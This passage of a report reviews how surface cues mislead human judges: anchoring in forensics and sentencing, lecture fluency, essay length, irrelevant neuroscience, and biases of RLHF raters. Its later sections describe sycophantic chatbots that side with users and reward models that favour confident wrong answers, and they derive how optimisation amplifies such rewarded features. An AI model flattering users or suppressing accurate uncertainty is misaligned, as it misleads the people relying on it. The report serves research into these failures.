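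The study probably overstates the harm. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms shown with correct suggestions to different mammograms shown with wrong ones, not the same mammograms with and without advice, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the cases were. Real systems might also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, in which case following them could improve accuracy overall. Still, the results suggest that when AI helps human raters, a rater who sees the AI's answer before forming a judgment may not provide an independent check on it.

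### Sentencing by dice

In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested a number that, unlike a computer's suggestion or a suspect's confession, was plainly irrelevant to the question. They gave 52 legal professionals in Germany the details of a shoplifting case and had them roll a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand, in months. The researchers had loaded the dice so that they always came up three or nine. Those who rolled a three gave an average sentence of 5.3 months, while those who rolled a nine gave 7.8. The 2.5-month difference in sentences was about 42 per cent of the six-month difference in demands, not far below the half that Kahneman and Klein reported for estimates of car prices.

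The same paper includes two experiments with 42 and 39 legal professionals, in which the number came from a journalist's question or from a demand described as random. Both produced the same pattern, and experience did not protect against it. But the samples were small, and small experiments that find a significant effect often exaggerate its size.

Other researchers have found anchoring in court decisions too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) asked US federal magistrate judges how much to award a badly injured plaintiff. Some judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case, which made the obviously false claim that the damages were below $75,000. These judges awarded 29 per cent less on average than judges who had not seen the request. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies and found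 a clear effect overall.

That is good support for anchoring in law generally, but weaker support for the dice result. Many legal anchors are demands by a prosecutor or plaintiff, who may know something about the case, so a judge could reasonably move towards them. The evidence on whether experienced judges respond as strongly to a number they know is random still comes from a few small experiments.

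### Judging first and looking later

The simplest remedy is to withhold irrelevant information, such as a confession, from the fingerprint examiner. But the examiner has to see the suspect's print to compare it, and in the Mayfield case seeing that print introduced the bias.

Linear sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling the order in which the examiner sees things. Krane, a biologist at Wright State University who helped to develop the method, traces it to a proposal from 2008 that analysts should reach conclusions about a crime-scene sample before looking at any suspect's. A version published in 2015 added that they should write those conclusions down. For a fingerprint, it works like this:

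1. A case manager keeps the police file and removes anything the examiner doesn't need, such as the suspect's criminal record.
2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features, and records how clear each one is and whether the print is good enough to use.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the earlier marks within limits, but must log every change and the reason for it, and the original marks stay on file.
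4. The case manager reveals any other relevant information in a fixed order, and the examiner records a judgement after each step. A later version of the method, by Dror and Kukucka, ranks information by how relevant and objective it is and how likely it is to bias the examiner.

A laboratory can add a verifier who goes through the same steps without knowing the first examiner's conclusion.

An examiner can still change a correct judgement to a wrong one, but the log makes the change visible. In the Mayfield case, a reviewer could have seen from such a log that every change to the original features had favoured a match. The examiner told the Inspector General that it was normal practice to ignore the original coding at this stage and look at the print afresh. FBI rules at the time neither prohibited this nor required a record of it. The Inspector General recommended that examiners document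 what they see in a crime-scene print before comparing it with anyone's prints, and that the laboratory introduce blind verification.

In *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison* (2015), Ulery's group reported that examiners added or deleted features in their markup of the latent print in about 90 per cent of the comparisons that ended in an identification. Many of these changes may have been improvements, since a clear print can help an examiner interpret a smudged one. This is why the method allows revisions.

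Most of the evidence for linear sequential unmasking is indirect. The experiments with misleading context show why examiners shouldn't see irrelevant information, and the Mayfield case shows how a suspect's print can alter what they see. Neither shows that laboratories using the full procedure make fewer mistakes. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested part of the idea with 19 veterinary radiologists assisted by an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. Recording an opinion first makes experts more independent, but whether it also makes them more accurate depends on how good the withheld information is.

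## Lectures, essays and explanations: fluency, length and technical decoration

Much of what AI models write is explanation, and human raters have to judge how good it is. Students evaluating a lecturer and teachers grading an essay have much the same task. Smooth delivery, greater length or technical terms can mislead them, partly because good explanations often have these features too.

### The Dr Fox lecture

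In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly tested whether a meaningless lecture, if impressive enough, could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something (Knight, *The Dr. Fox Effect*, 1977). They hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, called him Dr Fox and gave him an impressive false biography. He lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", about which he knew nothing. Armstrong (1980) describes the talk as a mixture of double talk, false logic, contradictions, irrelevant jokes and references to unrelated topics. Three audiences heard it, with half an hour set aside for discussion. They totalled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. In a questionnaire they called the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense.

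The experiment had no control group to hear the same actor give a sensible lecture in the same style, so we can't tell how much the nonsense lowered his ratings. The audiences were highly educated in subjects other than game theory, and may have blamed themselves for anything they couldn't follow. People can also find a speaker stimulating without believing they have learned anything. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new viewers and rejected the claim that it was a case of "educational seduction".

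A later experiment, whose abstract Discover magazine reprinted, made the missing comparison by varying both how much content lectures covered and how engaging the delivery was. After watching, the 207 students rated the lecture and took a 26-question test. When the delivery was dull, they gave higher ratings to lectures with more content. When it was engaging, their ratings were higher overall but no longer reflected how much content there was. Harman's employees similarly became less responsive to differences in sound when they could see the loudspeakers.

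Students also scored higher on the test after an engaging lecture, so they had some reason to reward the delivery. But their ratings of engaging lectures should still have reflected the content.

### Feeling that one has learned

In 2013 Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact, spoke unclearly and lacked flow. The content was the same in both videos. Students who saw the less fluent lecturer expected to remember less but recalled just as much, according to the summary in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019).

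Later studies agree that fluency makes students more confident, but disagree about whether it helps them learn. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues titled their paper *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found the same for online lectures, where fluency also raised students' ratings of the instructor. But in 2020 Miko Wilford, who had worked on the 2013 experiment, and other colleagues published *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*.

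Deslauriers and colleagues compared two teaching methods that did produce different amounts of learning. They randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard between two classrooms for two consecutive meetings. In the passive class, an experienced lecturer explained the ideas and solved example problems while the students filled in the answers on a handout. In the active class, the students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions. The two groups swapped methods for the second meeting. Both classes used the same slides and handouts, which the person who wrote the tests never saw.

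Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the passive one, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the passive class would report learning more than one from the active class about 65 per cent of the time, though the student from the active class would have the higher test score about 63 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to these reports would therefore give the passive class a reward about log(0.65/0.35), or 0.6, higher than the active class, which taught students more.

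The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. The students seem to have taken the effort of solving hard problems as a sign that they weren't learning. The survey offers some support for this. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for that rating, the teaching method made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. But "the instructor was effective" and "I learned a great deal" are so similar that one would expect the answers to match.

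Students who had known more physics beforehand were better at judging how much they had learned. The evidence is modest (p < 0.05) and comes only from students in an introductory course, but it suggests that knowing a subject gives some protection against being misled by a fluent presentation. Explaining the problem to students might also help. In a later course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of term telling students that fluency can mislead them. By the end of term, more than 65 per cent said they felt significantly better about active learning. But there was no comparison group, and students may come to like a method more without judging their own learning more accurately.

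### Longer and neater essays

Teachers grading essays respond to appearance, even though they know much more about the subject than their students do and can reread anything that seems doubtful. In a 1976 experiment, Markham had teachers and student teachers grade children's work copied out in better and worse handwriting. They gave higher marks to the work in better handwriting, regardless of its content.

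Researchers can test the effect of handwriting by copying out the same essay twice, but the effect of length is harder to test. In 2005 Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined graded sample essays for the SAT, an American university admissions test. He said that someone who graded them by length alone would match the grade they had been given more than 90 per cent of the time. Samples that illustrate each grade are likely to be unusually clear cases, so the pattern may be weaker among ordinary essays.

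Longer essays usually contain more ideas and evidence. Suppose length correlates with quality at 0.6, and quality correlates with the grade at 0.8. Even if graders ignored length, their grades would still correlate with it at 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, so only a higher correlation would be evidence that they were rewarding length itself.

The direct way to measure that bias is to add words without adding content, as Goldberg and colleagues did when they padded peer reviews. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated length from technical content in an experiment with 322 people. Readers found longer explanations of psychological findings more satisfying and, independently of length, preferred explanations that mentioned irrelevant neuroscience. These experiments are evidence that readers of explanations and reviews reward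 length itself, but the SAT essays can't show how large the bias is among essay graders.

### A sentence about the brain

The neuroscience effect first appeared in an experiment that Deena Weisberg and colleagues published in 2008. They used 18 psychological findings, each with a good explanation and a bad one that merely restated the finding. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know than when judging what they know themselves.

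Some participants read versions with added neuroscience, such as the claim that brain scans had traced the curse of knowledge to frontal lobe circuits known to be involved in self-knowledge. The claim identifies where in the brain this happens but doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, and it made the good explanations less satisfying to the experts. Knowing some neuroscience apparently did not protect the students from this effect, although only 22 were tested.

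The effect on non-experts has held up well. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) replicated it with college students. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin covered 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but highly significant effect. It was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they rated how convincing an explanation was.

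McCabe and Castel reported a related effect in 2008, that a brain image made the accompanying text more credible, but later studies have not supported it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the study ten times with nearly 2,000 people, combined their results with the original data and found little or no effect. Fernandez-Duque's team also found that a picture added nothing to the effect of the words. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, point out that people sometimes cite Weisberg's experiment as evidence about brain images, although its participants saw none.

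Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) compared experts with others in a larger test than the original. For *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, they recruited 430 people at six levels of expertise, from those without a high school diploma to postdoctoral researchers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Most participants rated four explanations, a good and a bad one with neuroscience, and a good and a bad one without.

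The benefit of the added neuroscience shrank as expertise rose (p < 0.001). In the fitted model, replacing a circular explanation with a real one doubled the odds of a higher rating. Adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain also doubled the odds among people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma. It made almost no difference among people with a science degree, and reduced the odds by about 40% among postdoctoral researchers and professors. These figures assume that the effect changes steadily from one level of expertise to the next. The levels also combine knowledge of neuroscience with general education, so the study can't show which of them protected the experts.

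In the study by Väth and colleagues, expertise did not clearly help people recognise a bad explanation. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and the gap did not grow significantly with expertise. Some experts with years in academia gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. Participants in a study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), who all had graduate training in a science or philosophy, did much better. Väth and colleagues report that they gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. In Väth's study, the choice of psychological finding affected ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did.

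Väth's team had begun with a classroom demonstration on a single topic, the curse of knowledge. Over 15 years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of an explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the sentence about the brain and 0.28 with it, while the bad one stayed close to zero either way. These undergraduates reacted more like Weisberg's experts than like her students, but with only one topic, this may reflect the particular explanation more than the students. Results also varied so much between years that the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings.

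### An equation that means nothing

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that researchers there were too easily impressed by equations. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this on 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees and experience reading research reports. They rated the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects the chances of getting a job. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of the first abstract for half the readers and to the end of the second for the other half. It said that the researchers had developed a mathematical model of "sequential effects", and an equation followed. The sentence came from a paper on reaction times and had nothing to do with either study.

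| Area of degree | Readers | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Among readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the equation's effect runs from about −5.9 to 3.3 points, so any benefit was probably small. Eriksson also says the effect was absent among readers with medical degrees, but there were only 16 of them, and their interval of −5.5 to 11.5 points is compatible with no effect or a large one.

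Experience with research did not protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Knowledge of the subject may not have helped much either. The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, and the equation impressed readers with degrees in the humanities or social science more than it impressed the scientists, although the first group was probably closer to the subject.

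Some of them may have given the researchers credit for the additional work of developing a model, which the extra sentence mentions, rather than being in awe of mathematics. That would be reasonable for a reader who can't check the equation. A mathematically trained reader is more likely to notice that the abstract never defines the symbols or mentions any sequential effects. If so, the readers were still wrong, but their mistake was to trust a claim they could not check. Eriksson did not test which explanation was right, or whether mathematical training itself made the difference. The experiment also used only one equation, and a direct replication with several would provide better evidence than the neuroscience studies can.

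### What an expert can check

Evidence from neuroscience and mathematics suggests that experts resist irrelevant technical material from fields they know. A neuroscientist can see that naming a part of the brain doesn't explain the curse of knowledge, but might be less critical of an irrelevant reference to economics. Outside neuroscience, non-experts are also drawn to explanations that include irrelevant material from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

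There is less reason to expect expertise to protect against fluency, confidence or length, because these contain no technical claim for an expert to recognise as irrelevant. The evidence is also thinner, since the experiments on fluency tested students and Dr Fox's audiences were not game theorists. The best evidence that such cues can mislead experts in their own field is Goldberg's experiment with padded reviews. However, the physics students who knew more were better judges of what they had learned. Researchers could test this directly by giving specialists a fluent and a halting version of the same flawed explanation in their own field, and counting how many found the flaw in each.

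## People who rate chatbot answers

### Who the raters are and how long they get

People who rate chatbot answers judge explanations of almost anything, so they often rate answers on subjects they haven't studied. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the people who produce training data as paid annotators, many of them contractors or crowdworkers who pick up small tasks through websites such as Prolific. Developers also hire specialists for some subjects and collect ratings from ordinary users, who judge the answers to their own questions.

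Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid Prolific workers 30 pence to score a pair of answers for overall quality and 60 pence to check a pair for errors. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than 83 seconds scoring a pair or less than 166 seconds checking one. In that time, the checkers had to read a request and two answers, look for ten kinds of error in each answer, and verify facts using Wikipedia or Google. That is about eight seconds for each kind of error in each answer, including the reading. The workers who only gave scores had no list of errors and were told to imagine being the user and rate how happy they would be with each answer.

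Almost all the measurements below come from crowdworkers or other ordinary adults. The exceptions compare crowdworkers with AI researchers, who are used to evaluating a model's answers but aren't specialists in the subjects the answers cover, so none of the results shows, for example, how a doctor would rate medical advice.

### Length and layout

Crowdworkers in Hosking's study gave longer answers higher scores, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. This is only a correlation, so it is weaker evidence of bias than the experiment with padded peer reviews.

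Raters may not be responsible for all the bias in a reward model trained on their choices, so researchers who look for raters' biases in these models can be misled. A reward model can favour long answers even when its labels do not. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons collected by Anthropic. With the original labels, answer length and reward had a correlation of 0.16. Wu then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the comparisons, which left nothing to learn about what people liked. The rewards shrank towards zero, but longer answers still tended to rank higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

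Evidence about layout also needs careful interpretation. Hosking and colleagues counted it as an error if an answer ignored a format or length the user had requested, which is a legitimate complaint. To test whether headings and bullet points themselves raise ratings, a researcher would have to show people the same words with and without that formatting.

### Confident mistakes

In Hosking's first experiment, one group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts and another group checked them for errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most. Factual errors had a much smaller effect, either because the raters didn't notice them or didn't mind them.

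A second experiment suggests that they often hadn't noticed. The researchers gave five AI models hidden instructions to answer in a particular style, such as cautious ("as if you are unfamiliar with the topic") or assertive ("as if you are very knowledgeable"). Crowdworkers checked the answers, and the researchers checked about 300 of them more carefully to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals and shows how often each group marked a factual error.

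| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the researchers marked errors about twice as often in assertive ones. If the researchers were right, the crowdworkers caught at most about 9 per cent of the errors in assertive answers and 57 per cent of those in cautious ones.

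The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so assertive answers may not have contained more errors than cautious ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers on assertive answers is far too big to be explained by chance. However, the researchers knew what the experiment was about, which may have influenced what they looked for. In the first experiment, they also generally recorded an error only when most of an answer's raters had marked it, which may have hidden errors that only a minority of workers spotted.

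Carelessness doesn't explain much of this. The researchers had included some answers to a different request, and workers rated these lower than the genuine answer more than 97 per cent of the time. But the workers also rated the misplaced answers as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad impression of the whole answer seems to have influenced their judgement of its facts, and an assertive tone may create a good impression that has a similar effect.

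This experiment used models from 2023, which made many more simple mistakes than current ones, so the error rates are out of date. Current models' mistakes are probably rarer but harder to spot, which would give a hurried rater even more reason to rely on tone.

### Hedged answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public sets of comparisons between answers for phrases that express doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", or certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Raters chose hedged answers 9 per cent less often than plain ones and 8 per cent less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain answers 9 per cent more often than emphatic ones. One of the four sets is synthetic, so some of these choices may not have come from people.

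The hedged answers may also have been worse. In another part of the study, Zhou's team asked nine models multiple-choice questions with four options. Answers that expressed certainty were correct 53 per cent of the time and hedged answers 32 per cent, so a rater who knew nothing about the subject would have been sensible to avoid the hedged ones.

A more recent test, of reward models instead of people, kept the answer the same and varied the hedge. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models became 22.6 per cent less accurate, on average, at recognising a correct answer when it expressed uncertainty. Given two wrong answers, all the models scored the one without a hedge higher. That is hard to defend as a judgement of quality, because a wrong answer does less harm if it warns the reader.

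Zhou and colleagues measured the value of such warnings with a game. Participants saw obscure questions about capital cities and answers from an AI called Marvin. They could rely on Marvin, gaining a point if the answer was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up for no points. In one version, Marvin was confident when right and hedged when wrong, and participants made the correct decision 97 per cent of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Over the next 30 rounds, Marvin's confidence was accurate again, but participants made the correct decision only 86 per cent of the time.

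In a separate test, people relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones, nearly 90 per cent of the time. Removing a hedge from a doubtful answer therefore makes people trust it more, even if no emphatic wording is added. Each version of the game had only 25 participants, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth. Still, accurate hedges helped the participants, and raters who habitually choose the unhedged answer will penalise such hedges.

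### Agreement with the user

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of agreement directly in three experiments with 2,405 US adults.

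Two of the experiments used disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose disputes where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong but the AI model GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

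In all three experiments, participants preferred the sycophantic model and trusted it more. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covers two of the experiments and reports that sycophantic replies received average quality ratings 9 per cent higher in both. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Judging by the margin of error, a randomly chosen participant from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59 per cent of the time.

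The sycophantic chatbot also made people about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. These changes may have been justified in some of the live chats, since nobody knew the other side of the story. The Reddit cases provide stronger evidence of harm because they came with an independent verdict, although a forum can also be wrong.

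People discussing their own conflicts have an obvious reason to like agreement, much as authors preferred favourable reviews of their own papers. Paid raters reading a stranger's conversation have less reason to, but the participants who only imagined being in a dispute also preferred the reply that took their side. Hosking also asked raters to imagine being the user. This may help raters notice what a user needs, but may also encourage them to reward what a user would like to hear.

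### Separating a cue from quality

Some of these preferences are reasonable. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, confident answers are more often right, and agreeing with a user who is correct isn't sycophantic.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer a definition that helps to separate these cases. A feature of an answer is spurious if

E[R | x, the other features] does not depend on that feature

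where R is the true quality of the answer, x is the prompt and E denotes the average. In other words, if two answers to the same prompt are alike in every other measured way, knowing which one has the feature doesn't help to predict which is better. The result depends on what the researcher has measured. If longer answers contain more useful steps and nobody has counted the steps, length will appear to be relevant to quality.

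If raters choose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, they may be biased towards length, or they may be good judges in a collection where the longer answer is better 60 per cent of the time. Researchers need other evidence to tell which is true, because both explanations predict the same preference data.

One approach is to change the cue without changing the content, as experimenters did with padded reviews. This is difficult when a model does the rewriting, because it may change the content too. When Hosking and colleagues asked models to sound cautious, the share of answers that refused the request rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims that could be wrong. Their lower overall rating was therefore partly due to a real difference in usefulness. Adding a fixed phrase to a finished answer avoids this problem.

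Another approach is to measure quality separately. Hosking's crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive answers, but the researchers' own check suggested that those answers were less accurate. Researchers can also track what users do with an answer, as Zhou did with decisions to rely on Marvin and Cheng did with people's willingness to apologise. This shows whether a highly rated answer also helps the user.

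These methods can't settle questions of taste. If a rater likes a chatty answer that is accurate and harmless, that preference is part of what the rating is meant to measure.

### Swapped choices

Wu also tested whether raters recognise their own choices, using a method that psychologists first tried with photographs of faces. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed them the answer they had selected and asked why it was better. Four times per worker, Wu secretly showed the other answer instead. The workers failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91 per cent).

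One participant chose an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus as the "morning star". The next page showed the answer the participant had rejected, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Most of the explanations were less damning than this one. AI raters, with some human checking, judged that only 21 per cent clearly described the swapped answer. They found that 34.5 per cent still fitted the original choice and 35.5 per cent were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". By the end of the study, 20 of the 50 participants had shown some awareness of the swaps, including nine who hadn't reported any at the time. Some may have noticed something odd but preferred to finish the task.

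Wu takes the results as evidence against the assumption that raters have stable preferences. But the participants made their choices before the swap, and the experiment doesn't show that those choices were arbitrary. Swaps were also easy to miss, because the page showed only one answer and didn't label it A or B. Wu did not test professional raters, who often see both answers throughout. The 91 per cent figure is therefore not an error rate for preference labels. The experiment does show that a rater's written explanation is weak evidence that the recorded choice is the one the rater intended.

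### Raters who contradict themselves

Repeated ratings test stability more directly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one person in the PRISM data rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Some of this variation could be reasonable if the other answers on the screen were different each time, but the range is still remarkable for a greeting.

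The best-known result from Ghafouri and colleagues concerns ratings of users' requests, not of chatbot answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Prolific workers rated how harmful 150 requests were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent of those raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests.

That figure is probably too high. In an appendix, Li's team describes simulated panels of five raters, which decided by majority whether each request scored above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of the raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all the raters on 17 requests, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The published figure seems to be the sum of these, 28 out of 150, or 18.7 per cent. If so, removing the inconsistent raters would have changed only 17 verdicts,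 or about 11 per cent. The team had also chosen mostly borderline requests, on which a small change in the panel can reverse the majority.

The measure of inconsistency has a problem too. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme and across random sets of requests of the same size. But Li's team had deliberately written requests that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who distinguishes between mild and serious requests about children will look less consistent than someone who rates them all near 100. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency.

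Their comparison of reworded requests is more convincing. When the same person rated two versions of essentially the same request, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. However, the comparison used only three pairs of requests, and a single researcher decided that the requests in each pair were equivalent.

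The two teams treat disagreement between raters differently. Li and colleagues think much of it reflects people's different values and that AI developers should preserve it. They found, for example, that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate requests as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers first need to know whether a rater has an opinion at all. They also warn that raters can each be consistent without judging the same thing. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both would pass a test of repeated ratings.

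### Shared working conditions

Most quality checks flag individual raters who are careless or unusual. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to a possible bias that these checks would miss. If raters work under similar stressful conditions, their preferences might all shift in the same way, and their agreement would make the labels look reliable.

Suppose rested raters choose between two equally good answers at random, while tired raters choose the longer one 70 per cent of the time. If tired raters provide half the labels, the longer answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model learns to favour longer answers. This happens even if raters tire independently of one another, as long as tiredness shifts their choices in the same direction.

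If their errors are also correlated, adding more raters reduces noise less than it should. When the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n raters is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred raters are worth about nine.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but do not measure the effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who label harmful content, with much less about those who compare ordinary answers. The same people may do both jobs, and strain from one could then affect the other. Public datasets seldom record a rater's hours, breaks or previous tasks, so outsiders can't easily check. The proposed audit would instead examine the style of finished models, including how quickly and strongly they offer emotional validation. A model could have acquired that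 style in other ways, so finding it would not show that tired or distressed raters were the cause.

### Researchers and crowdworkers on the same answers

Hosking's researchers found far more factual errors than the crowdworkers did, but the comparison doesn't show that expertise was the reason. The researchers were experts in language models, and they were checking product descriptions, news summaries and household instructions. They probably found more errors because they checked more carefully, and crowdworkers might do much better with more time and better pay.

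Wu also cites a finding that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF about 63 per cent of the time. Wu's own crowdworkers agreed with the existing labels on a selection of HH-RLHF comparisons only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Agreement of 63 per cent is consistent with a wide range of accuracy among the crowdworkers. If the researchers always chose the better answer, the crowdworkers did so 63 per cent of the time. If both groups were equally good and made independent mistakes, each chose the better answer about 75 per cent of the time. The crowdworkers could even have been the better judges. Hosking's comparison is more informative because factual claims can be checked, whereas HH-RLHF contains no independent record of which answer was better.

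## Which rater errors an optimiser finds first

People who rate chatbot answers respond to length, confidence and agreement, but the cue that sways them most may not be the one that changes a trained model most. Training makes some of a model's existing answers more likely and others less likely. A mild bias towards something the model does in half its answers can therefore initially have a larger effect than a strong bias towards something it does in one answer in a thousand. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for this trade-off to explain sycophancy, but it applies to any feature of an answer.

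### How reward changes behaviour

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises E_π[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀), the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy π₀. If training worked perfectly, it would arrive at

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the formula to get r = (1/β)(log(π*/π₀) + log Z) and substitute that into the objective, which becomes

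(1/β) log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 1, if one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

Now let g be 1 for answers that have some feature and 0 for the rest, so that the average of g is the feature's frequency. Under the trained policy that average is E₀[g · e^(βr)] / Z, where E₀ is an average over the base policy's answers. Subtracting the original frequency gives

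change in frequency = Cov₀(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov₀, is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages, again under the base policy. When the pressure β is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the change is about β · Cov₀(g, r).

Suppose that a share p of the base policy's answers have the feature, and that the average reward is R₁ with it and R₀ without it. The covariance is then pR₁ − p(pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀), which simplifies to p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀). So

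change in frequency ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the answers have the feature, 0.16 when a fifth do, and about 0.001 when one in a thousand does. If a model is sure of a fact and almost never endorses the false alternative, weak optimisation pressure will barely increase how often it does so.

Lamparth and colleagues, like many authors, use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse of β in this report, so the 0.02 in their main experiment would be 50 here. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying the pressure by ten, so values of β are not comparable between reward models.

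### A worked example

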